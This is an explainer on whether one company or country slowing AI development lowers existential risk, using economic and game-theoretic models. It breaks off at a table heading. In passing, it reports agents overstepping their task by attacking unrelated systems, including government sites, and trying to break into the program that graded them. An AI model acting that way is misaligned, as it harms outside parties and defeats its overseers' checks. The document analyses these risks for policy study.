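# Does Slowing AI Development Alone Reduce Existential Risk?

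## What it means for one actor to slow down

An actor slows AI development unilaterally when it develops artificial intelligence more slowly than it could, without an agreement that binds its rivals to do the same. The actor may be a company, a group of companies or a country. Supporters mainly hope to lower existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers and the heads of AI companies disagree about whether slowing down would do so. A delay may give everyone more time to make the technology safe, but it may also let a less careful developer build it first.

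The effect of one actor slowing down depends on how close it is to the frontier, which is the capability of the most advanced AI system in existence at a given time. A company far behind the frontier can stop work altogether without changing when dangerous AI arrives. If the leader stops, the frontier stands still only for the length of its lead, which is the time the next developer needs to reach the leader's present capability.

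### Who can slow, and by what means

An actor is racing if it develops at full speed, pacing if it goes no faster than its safety work advances, and pausing if it does not advance capability. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, insisted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing does not mean halting training. In *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, used a broader definition that counted three things as slowing: a general loss of speed, for instance because funding falls; a shift of people and money from riskier work to other work; and a halt to certain kinds of system until there is strong confidence that they are safe.

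A company can slow down at several points in a model's development. It can stop training already under way, as OpenAI did in September 2026 after its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) acted in unexpected ways on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It can delay the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data, as Anthropic did that November. Or it can finish a model and wait before using it to help develop the next one. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a 14-day wait at Anthropic between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to improve later models. Such a wait matters because AI systems now do part of the work of building AI.

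Holding back a release is a weaker way to slow AI development than it sounds, because the company can still use the model in its own research. Frontier capabilities may therefore keep advancing without anyone outside the company seeing it.

Staff can slow a company by leaving. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company (the work of giving AI systems the aims their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. One researcher's departure barely slows a large company, which can hire a replacement. If a resignation like this has a large effect, it does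 so by changing what other people believe.

Whether a slowdown is unilateral depends on which developers are being compared. Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Under such an agreement, no company in the group would be slowing alone, but the group as a whole would be slowing unilaterally relative to a Chinese developer outside it.

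A country is the largest single actor, since its laws can slow every company inside its borders at once. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called for the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate hard. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Under this conditional pause, one country stops first but resumes if others do not follow. President Donald Trump has shown no interest in such a pause. According to Condon, he told journalists in September 2026 that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

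### Why people expect existential risk from AI

The usual argument for existential risk from AI is about control. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their aims line by line, and training can leave a system with aims that nobody chose. In Grace's summary of the argument, artificial agents that surpass humans will have unacceptable values and act on them forcefully, until sooner or later humanity is gone. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human guidance, could bring such agents sooner than people can learn to check them. Amodei saw a small version of the problem in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worries that a more capable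 swarm with equally bad aims could do catastrophic damage. Amodei's example is hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, which is far short of extinction. Estimates of the danger vary widely. Grace reported in 2022 that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%. By November 2026, Amodei held in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices could make the risks "very small", while Lifland thought that this would take many years of slowdown.

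### Externality, best response and equilibrium

Three terms from economics and game theory recur in models of AI races, and a small restaurant can illustrate them all. When one party talks loudly, the party at the neighbouring table has trouble hearing, but the loud party does not bear that harm. This effect is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the person who decides.

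A best response is the choice that serves a player best, given what the others do. If the people at the next table talk quietly, the best response is to talk quietly too, because shouting is tiring, but if they shout, it is to shout as well.

A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player gains by changing only its own strategy. The restaurant has two equilibria, one where both tables talk quietly and one where both shout. Everybody is worse off when both shout, but neither table gains by lowering its voice alone.

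### The risk as a sum

Suppose that some actor will eventually build an AI system dangerous enough to threaten everyone. Let p(i) be the chance that actor i builds it first, and let r(i) be the risk of existential catastrophe if that actor does. The risk to the world, R, is then the sum over all actors:

R = p(1) × r(1) + p(2) × r(2) + …

One actor's slowdown can change this sum in four ways.

- The timing effect is the change in risk because dangerous AI arrives later. If safety research goes on in the meantime, the r terms fall, for rivals too where they can use the results.
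- The replacement effect is the change in risk because a different actor becomes more likely to build dangerous AI first. It works through the p terms.
- The response effect is the change in risk because rivals, acting on the interests they already have, alter their own speed or care. A rival that feels less pressed may test more, and a rival that sees a chance to win may test less. This mostly changes the r terms, though a rival that speeds up also shifts the p terms.
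- The persuasion effect is the change in risk because the slowdown alters what rivals, governments or the public believe and want.

A hypothetical example shows how these effects can offset each other. Company A is careful, with an r of 10%, and company B is less careful, with an r of 30%. A has a 60% chance of being first and B has 40%, so the risk to the world is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30%, or 18%. If A slows down and its chance of being first falls to 40% while B's rises to 60%, the risk rises to 22%, provided nothing else changes. If the delay also lowers each company's r by five percentage points, the risk is 17%, slightly below where it started. The result still depends on how B responds. The risk rises to 23% if B cuts its testing until its r reaches 35%, but falls to 14% if B relaxes and brings its r down to 20%.

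For two actors the whole change fits on one line. Write p′ for the chances after the slowdown and Δr for the change in each actor's r:

ΔR = p′(A) × Δr(A) + p′(B) × Δr(B) + [p(A) − p′(A)] × [r(B) − r(A)]

The last product, the replacement effect, is the chance of being first that A gives up, multiplied by how much more dangerous B is than A. If the two companies are equally dangerous, the effect is zero, and A can fall behind without adding risk this way. If A is more dangerous, the effect is negative, and A's slowdown reduces risk through replacement alone. The case for stopping is therefore hardest to make for a careful company, because replacing it adds the most risk.

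The formula counts only the risk from the first dangerous system, so it understates the total if several such systems arrive almost together, or if a second does the harm that the first did not. It also omits the possibility that advanced AI would protect humanity from other existential risks, an old argument for haste that Grace mentions. It distinguishes only between catastrophe and no catastrophe. Finally, the p terms add up to one only if somebody is certain to build a dangerous system, and a slowdown that persuaded enough people might leave some chance that nobody does.

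### How the question arose

Grace published the essay in December 2022, when, by Grace's account, people who worried about extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down. They mainly objected that if careful developers and the United States slowed down, reckless developers or other countries would build advanced AI first, which is the replacement effect. Grace replied that societies often hold back valuable technologies. The US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries also barely pursue human cloning or genetically altering people, without any explicit agreement. The comparison is limited because a country that gives up a strep vaccine does not fear that a rival will use one to dominate it.

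Grace also replied by re-examining the supposed race through a series of simple games. Two players each choose whether to build or pass, and building uses up one unit. In the first game, an arms race, a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. In the second, any building destroys everything, so both players lose ten units, in addition to the unit spent by each player who builds. In the third, any building destroys everything half the time. The payoffs to one player are as follows.

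| This player / the other player | Arms race | Certain ruin | 50% chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build / build | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| Build / pass | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Pass / build | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Pass / pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the arms race, building is the best response to anything the other player does. If ruin is certain, passing is always the best response. At a 50% chance of ruin, the best response is to copy the other player, as in the restaurant, so there are two equilibria. With these payoffs, a player no longer wants to build alone once the chance of ruin exceeds 45%, and building is a mistake even against a builder once it exceeds 90%. Grace stressed that the numbers are made up, so the thresholds are no more reliable than the numbers. Even so, whether the players are in a race depends on how dangerous they think the prize is.

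Grace also built a spreadsheet model close to the sum above, in which each player divides its effort between safety and capability. In this model, putting everything into safety is the better choice even in one setting that seems to favour racing. In that setting, AI that its makers have failed to align (to give acceptable aims) has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into capability, and a player who puts everything into safety drops from a 50% chance of winning to none. Safety is still the better choice because half of that player's safety work carries over to the rival, who then wins with a much safer system. In the formula, p(A) falls to zero, and R falls too because r(B) drops so far. The result depends heavily on the assumption that half the work carries over. If the rival ignored the safety work, the slower player would gain nothing by slowing down. Grace thought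 the models were probably not very good, and claimed only that it is far from obvious which speed is better.

Three months later, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), brought the question into the newspapers. The institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human existence, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed. The Decoder noted that they included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The institute wanted a public, verifiable pause that would "include all key actors", and a government moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. The letter was therefore not a call for unilateral restraint, though people often cite it as one. The institute also explained in its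 *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop AI research as a whole. Amodei later judged that the idea "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of strong ones.

By 2026 some of the people building AI systems were also asking for time. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing automated AI research. They cited the intense pressure on each company and country "not to unilaterally slow". In September Amodei endorsed a slowdown, and the heads of rival companies agreed within a day. Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, explained in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* why agreement might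 not lead to action. He said that the companies see a kind of prisoner's dilemma, the game in Grace's arms-race column, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Strictly, though, a player in a prisoner's dilemma would build even if it knew that the other would pass. A company that would hold back if it were sure its rival would too is playing the game in the last column.

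## How fast the world as a whole should go

Economists often study a risky technology by imagining a social planner, a single decision-maker who chooses for everyone. The planner has no rivals and counts everyone's gains and losses, so the planner's best speed is a benchmark for judging what one company or country does. In some models the planner would never switch AI on, while in others the planner would accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about how people value extra money and extra years of life, rather than from anything about AI.

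### Growth against danger

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones imagined an AI that raises everyone's consumption at a rate g per year but might kill everybody, with a constant hazard rate of d per year. A planner chooses only how long to run it. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−dT). If humanity survives, it keeps that level of consumption forever.

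Suppose the planner lets the AI run slightly longer. Consumption c rises at the rate g × c, and each extra unit is worth u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption. Against this stands a chance d of losing u(c), everything that life is worth, since Jones sets the utility of the dead at zero. The planner should carry on as long as

g × c × u′(c) > d × u(c)

Dividing both sides by c × u′(c) gives the point at which to stop:

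g = d × v(c), where v(c) = u(c) / [c × u′(c)]

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population size and the weight given to the future multiply both sides equally, so they cancel.

Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today. Policymakers typically value the life of a 40-year-old at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year. If AI adds 10% a year to consumption and carries a hazard rate of 1%, the risk from running it for a year is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. The gain is 10%, so the planner starts. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and the planner stops when v reaches 10. If the hazard rate is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12% and the planner never starts. Jones made up both hazard rates, and experts could easily disagree by more than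 one percentage point.

How soon v reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. Each doubling of consumption divides the value of one more dollar by 2^γ.

With γ = 1, which economists call log utility, v equals 6 + ln(c/c₀). It reaches 10 when ln(c/c₀) is 4, after consumption has risen about 55-fold. This takes 40 years at 10% growth a year, and humanity's chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67%. With γ = 2, v equals 7(c/c₀) − 1 and reaches 10 once consumption has risen by only 57%. This takes 4.5 years, and the chance of survival is 96%.

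The planner is so much more cautious when γ = 2 because utility then has a ceiling. In Jones's calibration, utility is 7 − c₀/c, so people today already have six sevenths of the maximum. Even infinite wealth would raise their utility by only a sixth, and gambling on it would risk all the utility they have now. Log utility (γ = 1) has no ceiling, so a large enough fortune can justify almost any risk. Most economists prefer values of γ above 1, which makes the 40-year result less credible than the other. The poor gain more than the rich from extra consumption, so they have more reason to gamble.

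### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model replaces the yearly hazard with a one-time chance of extinction when the AI is switched on. The planner compares a world with the AI to one without it, in which consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest chance of extinction the planner would accept.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
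|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For a planner with γ = 2, infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, but halving the death rate raises it to 29%. The ceiling on utility from consumption does not limit the value of extra years of life, and those years can be compared directly with the years that would be lost in a catastrophe. A person who would live 200 years instead of 100 if all went well has a reason to accept some risk of dying now.

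Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the planner stops discounting the future, because the planner is risking an endless future for a limited gain. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, because every later generation would also live longer. That figure is so high partly because the birth rate is fixed, which makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, where AI doubles the length of life, Jones found a limit of 50%.

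These limits treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think the 10% chance of extinction is worse, and Jones acknowledged that this view could lead to lower limits.

### What safety is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumed that AI is coming and worked out how much to spend on making it safer, whereas the choice discussed so far was whether to use AI at a given level of danger. Jones compared this with Covid-19, when Americans cut back economic activity and so in effect spent about 4% of GDP (a country's yearly output) to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

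Whether to spend that much depends on how far the money reduces the risk. In the baseline case, there is a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. A person's remaining life is valued at 180 years of consumption, γ is 2, and future generations are given no weight. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

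Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the main assumptions drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, the part of that share that spending a year's GDP would remove from 0 to 99%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, usually because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raised the average to 18.4%.

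The weakest part of the calculation is the effectiveness of spending, for which Jones had no data. The result still gives a rough idea of what a slowdown could be worth, because a slowdown gives up output for safety, as lockdowns did. If a slowdown cost 1% of GDP a year and improved safety as much as spending that amount directly, it would be worth the cost in about two thirds of Jones's simulations.

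In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner found that a planner might refuse the technology altogether. They assumed that explosive growth requires AI to take over the most important decisions, because human decision-makers would otherwise hold the economy back. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without a takeover and, in their main example, by 30% with one, unless the AI has the wrong aims and everyone dies at once. If γ is 1.5 and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, the planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance of that disaster. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, apparently a slip for a probability of 0.0028.) With log utility, the limit is 45%.

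The direction of this result deserves more weight than the exact figure of 0.28%. The published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level in this model. At γ = 1.5, people already have more than 99% of the utility they could ever get from consumption, so growth can add almost nothing. A year of life is also worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. With a more ordinary value of life, the planner would still be careful but would tolerate a risk of more than a fraction of a percent.

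Growiec and Prettner also considered disasters that happen long after a successful start, for instance because an AI's goals drift and nobody can correct them. Under the same assumptions, the planner would accept 30% growth followed by certain extinction only if the extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover.

### When standing still is dangerous

Jones's planner can end the danger by switching off the AI, but some dangers remain after progress stops. For example, if the world stopped all research today, it would still have nuclear weapons.

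A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology, while a transition risk arises once, in moving to a new level. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) traced the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and the name "transition risk" to Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. If the world moves through every level twice as fast, it spends half as long at each one and faces half the total state risk, even though the risk per year may climb faster at first. Moving faster leaves transition risk unchanged if each step is equally dangerous at any speed, and raises it if haste makes the steps more dangerous.

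A small example shows how the two combine. Suppose that crossing a dangerous stretch of technology takes 20 years at normal speed, with a state risk of 0.1% a year. The step at the end carries a transition risk of 1% at normal speed, and this risk rises in proportion to speed. If s is the speed relative to normal, the total risk is roughly

2%/s + 1% × s

The total risk is 3% at normal speed and 4.5% at half speed, so slowing down increases it. If the transition risk at normal speed is 10% instead, the total falls from 12% at normal speed to 9% at half speed. Stopping isn't the safest choice in either case, because a world that stops inside the dangerous stretch keeps accumulating state risk forever.

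In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner developed this reasoning into a model of economic growth and added an effect of wealth, also found in Jones's model: as people grow richer, they care more about staying alive relative to consuming more, so they give up a larger share of consumption for safety. Existential risk per year can then rise and later fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the inverted U that economists have drawn for other harms of growth. Faster growth makes the world rich enough to be safe sooner.

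In Growiec and Prettner's notation, the hazard rate in this model is

m = m̃ × C^ε × x^β

where C is consumption, x is the share of output that people consume rather than give up for safety, and the other letters are constants. Growth raises C and with it the danger. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if x falls towards zero fast enough to outweigh this. That does not have to mean poverty, since a tiny share of an enormous output can still be a lot.

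In the latest version of their paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers total risk. This is a serious objection to halting technology in general, but a weaker one to slowing AI, for two reasons.

One reason is that the 2024 argument is about accelerating all technologies together, including those that protect people. Slowing AI capabilities while safety research continues changes their relative speeds and can lower the danger at each level, which slowing everything equally would not do. In an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's work, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a reader objected that rushing through the dangerous period probably fails if its peak is high enough. The objection is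 right if waiting could lower the peak, but for state risk alone the height does not matter, because going twice as fast halves the area under the risk curve whatever its height.

The other reason is that people who worry about AI mostly fear a transition, when machines more capable than humans first act in the world. If that danger is large and preparation reduces it, AI resembles the example with a 10% transition risk. The case for speed is stronger for people who think engineered diseases or nuclear war threaten humanity more each year than a hasty transition to advanced AI would.

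### The cost of delay to people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might eventually prevent many of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom therefore considered when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would be best for people who already exist. He compared the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette.

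The simplest version offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which at present death rates for that age means about 1,400 years. If the chance of extinction is x, launching gives people more years on average when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold drops to 33% if AI adds only 20 years to each life. Even the lower threshold averages over gambles that most people would refuse. Bostrom noted that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once.

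The more useful version lets people wait while safety improves. The chance of disaster starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r, so a launch after t years carries a risk of p₀e^(−rt). People die at a rate of 1/40 a year before the launch, written m₀, and 1/1,400 a year afterwards, written m₁. The average number of years lived is greatest at

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. Some of the resulting delays are as follows.

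| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are worthwhile only when the danger is great and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety work achieves almost nothing, waiting mostly means that more people die of other causes. If safety improves very quickly, a short delay is enough.

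Bostrom then supposes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In the examples, risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, then by 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best plan is often to build the system quickly and then hold it back for a few months to a few years. If the world is five years from having such a system and the risk starts at 20%, the best plan in two of Bostrom's scenarios is to build it without delay and then hold it back for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This result contradicts the idea that slowing earlier is always better, but the plan requires someone who can hold back a finished system.

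The figures probably overstate the harm of waiting. A death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, matches an average of 40 remaining years, but it spreads the deaths evenly when most are decades away. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's people a year. If the starting risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a year's delay saves 2% of people on average and loses less than 0.75%. It would then be worth waiting several years rather than eight months.

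Other replies concern whose interests count. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as mostly an argument for rushing and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he is among those whom earlier medical progress might save, but he fears dying in an AI catastrophe before he reaches 65. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic wrote that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, but that people will quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. The critic added that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that the interests of existing people are only one part of a more plausible moral view, and that it is worth working out what that part implies.

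Counting future generations makes a large difference to the best time to launch. In Binder's model, which counts the whole future of humanity, it is best to launch once another year of waiting would raise the chance of a safe launch by no more than the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, the best wait is about 29 years, by which time the risk from AI is just under 1%. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

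### What a world without rivals leaves out

A planner who delays AI delays it for everyone. The planner's chance of building dangerous AI first is always 100% in the sum that gives the risk to the world, so only the timing effect remains. None of these models can measure the replacement, response or persuasion effects.

Bostrom acknowledged that nobody fully controls the timing. A leading developer could spend its lead on precautions, but Bostrom put current leads at a few months, so no company could impose the nine-year wait in the table by itself. Holding back would also delay cures by less. If a competitor launches three months later, patients wait three months for new cures, however long the first company holds back. The case for holding back then depends on how much safer those three months make the first launch, and how the competitor's system compares with the one it replaced.

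## Why one actor's best choice can differ from the world's

A company or a country competes for gains that come partly at its rivals' expense, and it bears only part of the harm if its AI causes a catastrophe. The best speed for it can therefore be faster than the best speed for the world, even if everyone agrees on the size of the risk.

### The gain and the risk from extra speed

Suppose an actor can go slightly faster by skipping some tests. This raises its chance of winning the race by Δp and the chance of catastrophe by Δr. If winning is worth W more to the actor than losing, and a catastrophe would cost it C, a selfish actor skips the tests when

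Δp × W > Δr × C

The world gains less from a win than the actor does, because part of W is customers, profits or power that a rival would otherwise have had. The world also has far more to lose, because a catastrophe harms everyone else too.

Suppose that ten companies each have a 10% chance of winning. For the people who run a company, winning is worth 20 units, and a catastrophe, which would kill them too, is a loss of 100. By skipping tests, one company can raise its chance of winning to 15%, but this raises the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point. The company gains 5% of 20, or 1 unit, and loses 0.5% of 100, or half a unit, so it skips the tests. If all ten companies do this, each is back at a 10% chance of winning, the risk has risen by five percentage points, and each company is 5 units worse off. Selfish developers can therefore make themselves worse off, even without counting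 the harm to the rest of humanity.

An actor that cares equally about everyone takes the catastrophe's full harm into account, but it may still race. In the earlier example, the careful company A poses a 10% risk if it builds dangerous AI first, and the less careful company B poses a 30% risk. Every ten percentage points that A adds to its chance of being first lower the world's risk by two points, so A should speed up if its haste adds less than two points of risk. But B may be just as altruistic and believe that its own risk is 10% and A's is 30%. If each speeds up to add ten points to its chance of being first, and each one's haste adds one point of risk, each believes it has made the world one point safer. In fact, their gains cancel out and the risk rises by two points.

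Grace's 2023 TIME article, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, illustrates this kind of reasoning with a crowd standing on thin ice. Everyone could reach riches on the far shore by walking carefully. One person knows that running might break the ice, but expects someone else, Bob, to run anyway, and trusts their own footing more than Bob's.

### When the size of the catastrophe drops out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), first circulated in December 2025, describes conditions under which even the risk of a very large disaster would not frighten rivals into waiting.

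Two rivals are ready to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work that humans can. The first to deploy, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and creates a value V, of which the other player, the follower, receives a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. The expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

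Follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I / [(1 − 2S) × π], whatever the value of D.

A player without a rival would compare deploying with doing nothing, which yields zero. If S is zero, this player deploys only when V exceeds [I + (1 − π) × D] / π, which does depend on D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. Inside it, a player expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway, because it expects to lose more by coming second. A planner acting for both players would set a still higher threshold, since in a catastrophe they lose 2D between them.

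The table shows how large V must be for deployment to be worthwhile if the AI is 80% likely to be safe, deployment costs 1, and the follower gets nothing.

| Cost of catastrophe to each player | With a rival | Without a rival | For both players together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 11.25 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 51.25 |

If V is 5 and a catastrophe causes a loss of 20, the leader expects to lose 1 and the follower 4, so each player tries to deploy first. Making the catastrophe five times worse does not change the threshold for a player with a rival, but it widens the suicide region from 5 units to 25.

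The result depends on Tan's assumption that if one player waits, the rival deploys when that player would have, with the same chance of safety. Safety improves with research time, but waiting adds none because the rival's deployment ends the game. The players are also identical, suffer equally in a catastrophe and care only about average outcomes. Under these assumptions, a player that holds back gives up the prize without making anyone safer. The players' combined payoff is the same whoever leads, so holding back does no harm either and the replacement effect is zero.

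A more general version lets the chance of catastrophe differ when the player waits. Call that chance w. If the follower still gets nothing, deploying is better when

π × V > I + [(1 − π) − w] × D

The term in square brackets is the amount by which waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe. In Tan's main model this amount is zero, so D has no effect. Tan contrasts this model with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that does not strike first keeps the peace. In the standoff, w is zero, and a worse catastrophe is a stronger deterrent.

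AI could fall between these cases. If waiting makes a catastrophe less likely, the size of the catastrophe affects how large the prize must be for a player to deploy. Suppose that waiting cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, perhaps because the rival feels less hurried and tests more. The prize must then exceed 3.75 if a catastrophe means a loss of 20, and 13.75 if it means a loss of 100. A player with a prize of 5 would deploy in the first case and wait in the second.

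The term in square brackets can also be negative, if a player thinks its rival's AI would be more dangerous than its own. Tan calls the resulting extra reason to deploy the saviour premium. Suppose a player puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 75%. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 20, the threshold falls from 1.25 to zero, so the player would deploy an AI with almost no economic value to stop its rival from going first. In this case a larger catastrophe strengthens the motive to race, and the people most afraid of AI may have the strongest reason to build it quickly. Tan finds this reasoning in public remarks by Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Such remarks are weak evidence of motive, since a company racing for profit would also have reason to give the same explanation.

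If the leader can verify that its rival won't be able to deploy for some time, Tan expects it to weigh deployment as though it had no rival. But Tan warns that verification could backfire near the end of a race, because a lagging player that learns it is about to lose might deploy an unsafe system in self-defence.

### Do developers already bear enough of the risk?

Tan's players race even though a catastrophe would ruin both of them. Others have argued that developers' own exposure to the danger already gives them enough reason to be careful. This argument came up in May 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), Nate Sharpe blamed the rush to build AGI partly on a coordination problem in which people might privately think it mad to race without firm safety guarantees, but nobody wants to hold back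 while others continue.

Matthew Barnett disagreed in a comment on Sharpe's essay. A factory can dump its waste on its neighbours, but the engineers and investors behind an AI that kills everyone would die too. The main benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would also reach people outside the company that finishes first. Barnett concluded that each company already takes much of the social gain and loss into account. On this view, companies go at different speeds because they disagree about the size of the risk and the value of growth, which is a dispute about facts and forecasts rather than a trap.

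Barnett based this argument on Jones's model of growth and extinction, which partly supports it. Population size makes no difference in that model, so a selfish person who received an average share of the gains and losses would choose the same speed as the planner. Their choices differ when winning brings the selfish person something extra.

Another commenter replied that this extra benefit is large. A company whose models are a few months behind may lose money on every sale while its competitors earn margins of 50%. Some company heads, and many governments, also fear what their rivals would do with AGI. A developer's leaders may reason that a catastrophe would kill them whoever caused it, and that their competitors are at least as dangerous, so they might as well accept a little more risk for a better chance of winning. Each developer that does so raises the baseline risk against which the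 others judge their next step, as in the example of the ten companies. The commenter thought that most company leaders who expect to build AGI would want a year or two of safety testing if they had no competition, though not a permanent ban.

Barnett accepted that competition speeds up development, but doubted that it makes the present pace much faster than the best one. Barnett argued that most heads of large technology companies want ordinary profits rather than power over everybody else, and that some pressures slow development. For example, politicians who restrict AI can get credit at home while the losses fall on the whole world. Barnett added that if companies wanted everyone to slow down but felt unable to do so alone, we would expect them to lobby for slower progress internationally, and Barnett knew of no such lobbying.

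The 2026 calls for a slowdown from company heads and employees count against Barnett's explanation on this test. Their change in position may partly reflect new beliefs about the danger, which would fit that explanation. But if only their beliefs about the risk had changed, they could have slowed their own companies. They asked for a slowdown that included their rivals, as we would expect if the other commenter were right.

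### Four games and what restraint achieves in each

Whether holding back alone makes sense depends on two comparisons. If the rival holds back, the actor compares racing alone with holding back together. If the rival races, the actor compares racing too with holding back alone. Each comparison can favor either choice, so there are four possible games.

The table gives one player's expected payoffs. Winning is worth +10, coming second −10 and a catastrophe −100. If both players hold back, the payoff is 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The games differ only in the chances of catastrophe.

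| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | Restraint always best |
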